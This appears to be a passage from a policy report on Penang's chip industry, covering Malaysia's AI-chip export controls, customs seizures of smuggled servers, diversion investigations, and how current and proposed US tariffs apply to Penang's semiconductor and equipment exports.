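Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, Malaysia's regular control list, would remove much of this uncertainty, because listed goods need a permit whether or not the exporter suspects misuse. MITI said in July 2025 that it was reviewing whether to add the chips, but there is no clear public evidence that it has added them. News reports in autumn 2026 still described the July 2025 measure as the relevant control, which suggests that the chips remain off the list.

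The permit requirement also applies only when chips leave Malaysia. The country requires no licence to import them and does not make data centres disclose their end users, according to Teoh.

### Seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Customs announced two large seizures in 2026, both in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The details come from The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

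| | June seizure | October seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of inspection | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.9 million | About RM50 million (US$12.2 million) |
| False description | "Computer components" | Electric components |
| Intended destination | Another Asian country | Another Asian country |

The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, so they probably contained newer chips or more of them. Customs linked that shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, including the one in June. That leaves at least three attempts unexplained.

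Customs called in a Malaysian company after each seizure. Both times, customs did not disclose the destination, citing continuing investigations, and in October it also declined to give details of the chips' origin. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the servers were going to China, although false labels and an undeclared re-export are consistent with that.

Penang has a stake in how well these checks work because its planned free commercial zone would handle the same kind of air freight. If smugglers moved there to avoid Kuala Lumpur, legitimate chip shipments could face more inspections and delays.

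### The investigations without published findings

Malaysian police have been investigating alleged AI-chip diversion since April 2025. They are examining whether traders used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part. MITI is leading the effort, which also involves the central bank, tax authority, communications regulator and customs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

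After 19 months, the home minister called the investigation "very complex" and said police had kept MITI informed. He did not say whether the evidence supported the allegations. The Straits Times also reported that a separate 2025 inquiry into a Chinese company's use of Nvidia servers in Malaysia found no evidence of illicit trade.

Malaysia is also reviewing past shipments. On 19 November 2026, the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would check whether chips brought into or through the country had been re-exported, and whether those shipments complied with Malaysian law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

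The alleged false statements in the Aperia case ended in February 2025, five months before Malaysia introduced its AI-chip measure. If the servers left Malaysia before July 2025, they may not have needed a Malaysian permit. The review could therefore find that chips went to China without any breach of Malaysian law, which would not resolve the American concern.

### Is Malaysia a major diversion route?

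AI chips probably reach China through Malaysia, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how many. The Department of Justice says it has charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. That total covers every route, and its statement gives no separate figure for Malaysia.

The most direct evidence comes from Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Servers containing banned Nvidia chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and Gigabyte traced their serial numbers to shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (The Star, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*, 2026). Serial numbers are much better evidence than a suspicious customs form because they connect individual machines to a buyer, but they do not show who moved the machines afterward or which route they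 took.

In August 2025 the US charged two Chinese nationals with illegally sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from California to China through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore. Given this case, the Aperia case, the Gigabyte servers and the airport seizures, Malaysia's reputation for chip diversion is unlikely to be due to one rogue trader.

Malaysia's large chip imports are weaker evidence of smuggling, because many of the chips may have stayed in Malaysia while Chinese companies used them remotely. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. BIS now restricts such remote use too, but counting it as smuggling would exaggerate how many chips left the country.

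### Do Malaysia's controls work?

Malaysian customs has caught some shipments, finding 102 servers in two inspections. The servers were falsely labelled, which suggests that the smugglers expected an honest declaration to cause trouble. Before July 2025, customs would have had a weaker legal basis for stopping the shipments.

But the two seizures were together worth about US$25 million, compared with US$390 million of transactions in the Singapore case. The amounts are not directly comparable, because prosecutors have not shown that all the servers in the Singapore case were diverted. Still, a single trading network could handle far more equipment than Malaysia has publicly reported seizing.

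The Gigabyte servers cast more doubt on the claim that the controls work. Gigabyte shipped them after Malaysia's permit requirement took effect, so if they passed through Malaysia on their way to Shanghai, the requirement failed to stop them. The October seizure also suggests that the syndicate kept operating after losing 72 servers in June.

More seizures could mean better enforcement or more smuggling. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many shipments customs inspects, how many permits MITI refuses, and whether prosecutors win convictions.

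## Which US tariffs apply to Penang's chips, and how has Penang responded?

Most chips from Penang enter the United States free of the import duties that President Trump has introduced since April 2025. The general 10% duty on Malaysian goods exempts semiconductors, and a separate 25% chip tariff covers only a few AI products. Makers of electronic equipment have less protection from these duties. The US government has been planning a much broader chip tariff since 2025, but apparently had not decided on one by early December 2026.

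### From 24% to 10%

Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April 2025, setting Malaysia's rate at 24%. A week later he paused the higher rates and left a 10% duty on most countries. In July he threatened Malaysia with 25%, then settled on 19% from 7 August. Semiconductors were exempt throughout, and the exemption soon expanded to computers and smartphones.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. Trump replaced them with a 10% duty under a law that limits such duties to 150 days. As the limit approached in July, he imposed new duties on dozens of countries, according to WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026).

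The new duties have a different legal basis, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US retaliate against unfair trade practices. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that 60 economies had failed to ban imports made with forced labour, or to enforce such a ban. The complaint against Malaysia is therefore about the goods it allows in, not working conditions in Penang's factories. USTR's *Fact Sheet* gives a rate of 10% for economies that have committed to a ban and 12.5% for the others.

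| Period | Extra US duty on most Malaysian goods | Semiconductors |
|---|---|---|
| April to early August 2025 | 10%, after a brief 24% | Exempt |
| 7 August 2025 to February 2026 | 19% | Exempt |
| February to 23 July 2026 | 10% (temporary) | Exempt |
| Since 24 July 2026 | 10% (forced labour) | Exempt |

The 10% US tariff on Malaysian goods comes on top of each product's standard duty, according to Wiley's *New Forced Labor Tariffs Imposed on 60 U.S. Trading Partners* (2026). Some chipmaking equipment is excluded from the tariff, which could help Penang's machinery companies. But exporters need to check each machine's customs code, because equipment used in a chip factory doesn't automatically qualify for the exclusion.

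TrendForce's *US June Durable Goods Orders Edge Up* confirms that semiconductors remain exempt and notes that Section 301 duties have no 150-day limit, so they could last much longer than the temporary tariff. Opponents have already challenged the Section 301 duties in court, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn.

### What does the US-Malaysia trade agreement promise?

Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It kept the US reciprocal tariff on Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted some products, in exchange for better access to Malaysia's market and other commitments. Malaysia agreed to align with US export controls on sensitive technology and to stop its companies from undermining them.

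The agreement had not been ratified by late July 2026, according to Malaysiakini's Tamil edition (2026). Malaysia still got the lower forced-labour tariff rate of 10% because of its commitments in the agreement. It would have two years after ratification to change its forced-labour laws. Thompson Hine's *USTR to Implement Tariffs in Section 301 Forced Labor Investigations* (2026) confirms that a commitment in such an agreement is enough to qualify for the 10% rate.

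Both governments are therefore already bargaining over an agreement that is apparently not in force. Malaysia cites the 19% rate as a ceiling on all US tariffs. The US agreed to that rate as part of its reciprocal tariffs, which no longer exist, so the rate does not clearly protect chips from a separate semiconductor tariff.

### The next general tariff

On 25 November 2026, USTR (2026) concluded that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that burdened US commerce. It proposed a tariff of up to 18% on Malaysian goods. The rate could rise to 25% if USTR is dissatisfied with the talks or Malaysia's commitments under the trade agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Because those commitments include export controls, a dispute over AI chips could in principle raise the tariff on unrelated Malaysian products.

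The governments describe the proposed 18% tariff differently. Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports that trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament the total could reach 28%, the proposed 18% plus the existing 10%. But Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that USTR took existing Section 301 duties into account, so the new rate would not simply be added to them. On that reading, the combined Section 301 duty would be 18%, just below the 19% ceiling, and Johari's 28% looks like a worst case.

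The table compares the proposed ceilings with the current forced-labour rates, which come from EY's *USTR finalizes Section 301 forced labor tariffs on 60 economies* (2026).

| Economy | Forced-labour duty now | Proposed excess-capacity ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 10% | 18% |
| Thailand | 12.5% | 18% |
| Indonesia | 10% | 18% |
| Vietnam | 12.5% | 35%, or 20% with a trade agreement |
| Singapore | 12.5% | 20%, or 10% with a trade agreement |
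| India | 10% | 25%, or 17% with a trade agreement |
| Taiwan | 10%, including the standard duty | 15%, including the standard duty |
| South Korea | 12.5%, including the standard duty | 15%, including the standard duty |

Johari said in July that the 10% rate would not hurt Malaysia's competitiveness, because most countries faced 12.5%. The November proposal would weaken that argument, because Singapore could end up with a much lower rate than Malaysia, and so could Taiwan on most products.

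Malaysia denies having excess capacity that distorts world markets, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia rejects U.S. excess-capacity claims* (2026). Johari said the US had counted inputs that Malaysian factories import from countries with excess capacity. That reasoning is awkward for Penang, whose factories specialise in processing and assembling parts made elsewhere.

This tariff probably wouldn't apply to chips either. 안 (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reports that the US notice excludes semiconductors and that its annex also excludes IT equipment. Penang companies that make other kinds of equipment have the most at stake. They have until 5 January 2027 to ask to speak at the hearings, and Malaysia expects a final rate in the first quarter.

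### The separate tariff on chips

The exemptions for chips partly result from Trump's plan to tax them separately. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that the Commerce Department considers a threat to national security. The department opened an investigation into semiconductors on 1 April 2025, the day before Trump announced the reciprocal tariffs. In August he threatened a 100% tariff on chips, with an exemption for companies building factories in the US.

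The tariff that took effect on 15 January 2026 was much narrower. It is a 25% duty on products that meet three conditions, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*:

1. The product falls under one of three customs codes for computer units and parts.
2. It is, or contains, a logic chip in one of two performance ranges. One range is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The other is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200.
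3. The importer cannot claim an exemption based on how the product will be used.

These ranges are very narrow. Nvidia's H100 has a high enough TPP for the first range, but its memory is too slow, at roughly 3,350 gigabytes per second. White & Case concludes that the targets are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and that the real purpose is to collect money on sales to China. Under a licensing policy introduced at the same time, these chips must be tested in the US before export to China, and importing them for testing triggers the duty.

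Seven uses within the US are exempt from the 25% duty: data centres, repairs, research and development, start-ups, consumer electronics, civilian industry and the public sector. The data-centre exemption is worth the most. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that US$143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026, and importers paid hardly any of the duty on them.

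A Commerce Department review could remove that exemption. The review was due on 1 July but was still unpublished on 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association that removing the exemption would cost the US economy US$90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. The association represents large technology companies that buy these chips, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

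On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broader chip tariff was coming. Companies that commit to US manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. Ma (2026), writing in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported less specifically that these companies would get tariff relief and that companies producing elsewhere should expect to pay (*US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*).

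In December, Washington was still using the threat of tariffs to press Samsung and SK hynix, the South Korean memory-chip makers, to expand production in the US, according to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026).

The tariffs' effect on Penang depends largely on which companies qualify for relief. Intel manufactures in the US, so it could probably claim relief, perhaps even for chips it packages in Penang. A company with no American factory might get none. The January proclamation promised preferential treatment to companies investing in US chip production and "certain parts" of the supply chain, but did not specify whether packaging plants count.

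If they do, the policy would reward companies for building in the US the kind of factory that Penang specialises in. SK hynix's US$4 billion packaging and research facility, already under construction in Indiana, shows that packaging can move to the US, but mass production there is not planned until the second half of 2029.

A tariff with different rates for different countries would also need rules of origin to decide which country's rate applies to a processor with a Taiwanese die packaged in Penang. White & Case noted in January that trade negotiators had not fully settled such questions.

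### Three Penang products at the US border

Suppose an American importer buys three products from Penang. The prices are invented.

The importer of a simple packaged chip costing US$10, such as a power-management chip, pays no tariff. Semiconductors are exempt from the forced-labour duty, and Section 232 doesn't apply because the chip isn't a computer part and its performance is nowhere near the covered ranges. A broad 25% chip tariff would add US$2.50, unless the importer qualified for relief.

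A US$30,000 AI accelerator board with an H200 chip meets the technical conditions for the 25% duty, which would be US$7,500. The importer can avoid the duty by declaring that the board is for a US data centre, but may later need documents to prove it. The same board would incur the duty if it were imported for testing and then sent to China. A board with a newer, more powerful chip could fall outside both technical ranges and incur no duty, wherever it went.

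The importer should also check that the board's customs code is exempt from the 10% general duty. Goods charged a Section 232 tariff are exempt from this duty, but goods that avoid the Section 232 tariff because of their use are not automatically exempt.

**An industrial control unit** costing US$1,000 contains several exempt chips, but customs classifies the whole unit as equipment. Unless the unit's own tariff code is exempt, the importer pays US$100, plus any standard duty. If USTR adopts the 18% rate and counts the existing duty towards it, the importer will pay US$180. Under Johari's reading, the total would be US$280.

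A broader chip tariff could raise the cost of equipment like this. *US considers sweeping new tariffs on foreign semiconductors* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that the proposed duties would target consumer electronics and servers. Taxing finished goods would stop companies from avoiding a chip tariff by putting the chips into products abroad, but it would also raise prices for American buyers.

At present, therefore, a Penang company that assembles equipment may face a higher tariff than the neighbour that packages the chips inside it.

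### How can tariffs hurt a chip that never goes to the US?

Many of Penang's chips go to factories elsewhere in Asia before they reach a consumer. A radio chip from Penang might go into a module in one country, and that module into a phone in another. If the US taxes the phone and its price rises, Americans may buy fewer phones. The phone maker then orders fewer chips from Penang, even though nobody has paid a tariff on the chip itself.

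The effect on chip orders depends on sales of the finished product. If a tariff reduces phone sales by 5%, orders for a US$2 chip in each phone also fall by about 5%, even if the chip itself is exempt. This is the main risk for Inari, which ships nothing directly to the US.

Lower demand for AI servers could hurt Penang more. If Washington ended the tariff exemption for data centres and cloud companies built less, Penang could lose orders for networking chips, power chips and test machines as well as AI processors. Cloud companies might move some construction to other countries, including Malaysia, where Penang's suppliers could recover part of the business. But US export controls now make it harder for non-American data centres in Malaysia to buy AI processors.

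Uncertainty about a tariff may give companies good reason to delay investment, even if the tariff never takes effect. A packaging plant takes years to build and pay off, and a company cannot easily decide where to put one when the future duty on its products could be zero or 100%.

### How has Penang responded?

Some companies delayed investments in 2025, and one minister warned that 100,000 jobs were at risk. Chief minister Chow Kon Yeow expected American companies to bear much of the harm, and those companies could lobby Washington more effectively than a Malaysian state government.

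Penang cannot negotiate tariffs itself because trade policy belongs to the federal government, which has kept talking. The Star's *Malaysia engaging with US chipmakers amid tariff, export concerns, says PM Anwar* (2026) reported that Malaysia was discussing tariffs and export restrictions with American chipmakers. Two days earlier, exporters in George Town, Penang's capital, were told not to worry about the excess-capacity tariff because current rates were unchanged and negotiations would continue (The Star's *Additional US tariffs* (2026)). That advice is reasonable for a chip packager, but an equipment maker quoting prices for next summer has more reason to worry.

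The state's longer-term plan is to do more valuable work, such as chip design. In 2024, before the tariffs, it launched Penang Silicon Design @5km+, which includes a chip-design park, a start-up incubator and a training academy. Design could bring Penang income from chips that other countries manufacture and package, but it would not protect the state from a fall in American demand. The November 2026 licence rule has also made it harder for new Malaysian designers to get advanced chips made.

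Penang is also moving into more advanced packaging. ASE opened its fifth plant there in February 2025, and TF-AMD began bumping and wafer testing that October. Both companies had committed to these expansions before the tariffs, so the openings are weak evidence that tariffs did no harm. In December 2025, Anwar said Intel would invest another RM860 million in its Malaysian assembly and test operations. Intel's decision is more informative because the chip investigation was still unresolved.

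### Did the warnings come true?

Penang's electrical and electronics exports apparently rose by 22% in 2025 and reportedly by more than 80% in the first half of 2026. Even if the second figure is somewhat inflated, it is hard to reconcile with serious damage from tariffs.

But it is hard to tell from this export growth what effect the tariffs had. Chips were exempt, so the feared 100% duty never took effect. Some buyers probably ordered early in 2025 in case it did. Then the AI boom pushed up demand and prices. Exports might have grown even faster without the tariffs, particularly at companies making equipment that was not exempt.

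Exports are also a poor guide to jobs, because a factory can double the value of its exports without hiring anyone. If the ratio of local value to exports had stayed at its 2024 level, the extra RM79 billion apparently exported in 2025 would have added only about RM9 billion to Penang's economy.

The loss of 100,000 jobs, almost half of Penang's electronics workforce, would be hard to miss. There is no sign of losses near that scale, and the state was short of skilled workers in 2026. The warning makes more sense as an estimate of what a severe tariff could do than as a forecast of the actual tariffs' effects.

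The evidence on investment is mixed. Delays in 2025 hurt investment, and export figures don't reveal whether companies decided against building factories. But MKS has continued with its Penang factory, and more Chinese chip companies have been setting up in Malaysia. US tariffs on China may have encouraged some of them.

Penang's smaller firms are in a weaker position than these investors. Intel can build in Arizona as well as Penang and may earn tariff relief by doing so. A local company that makes metal parts or test equipment for a handful of factories does not have that option. If its customers postpone an expansion, it loses orders even if the US never imposes tariffs on the chips.
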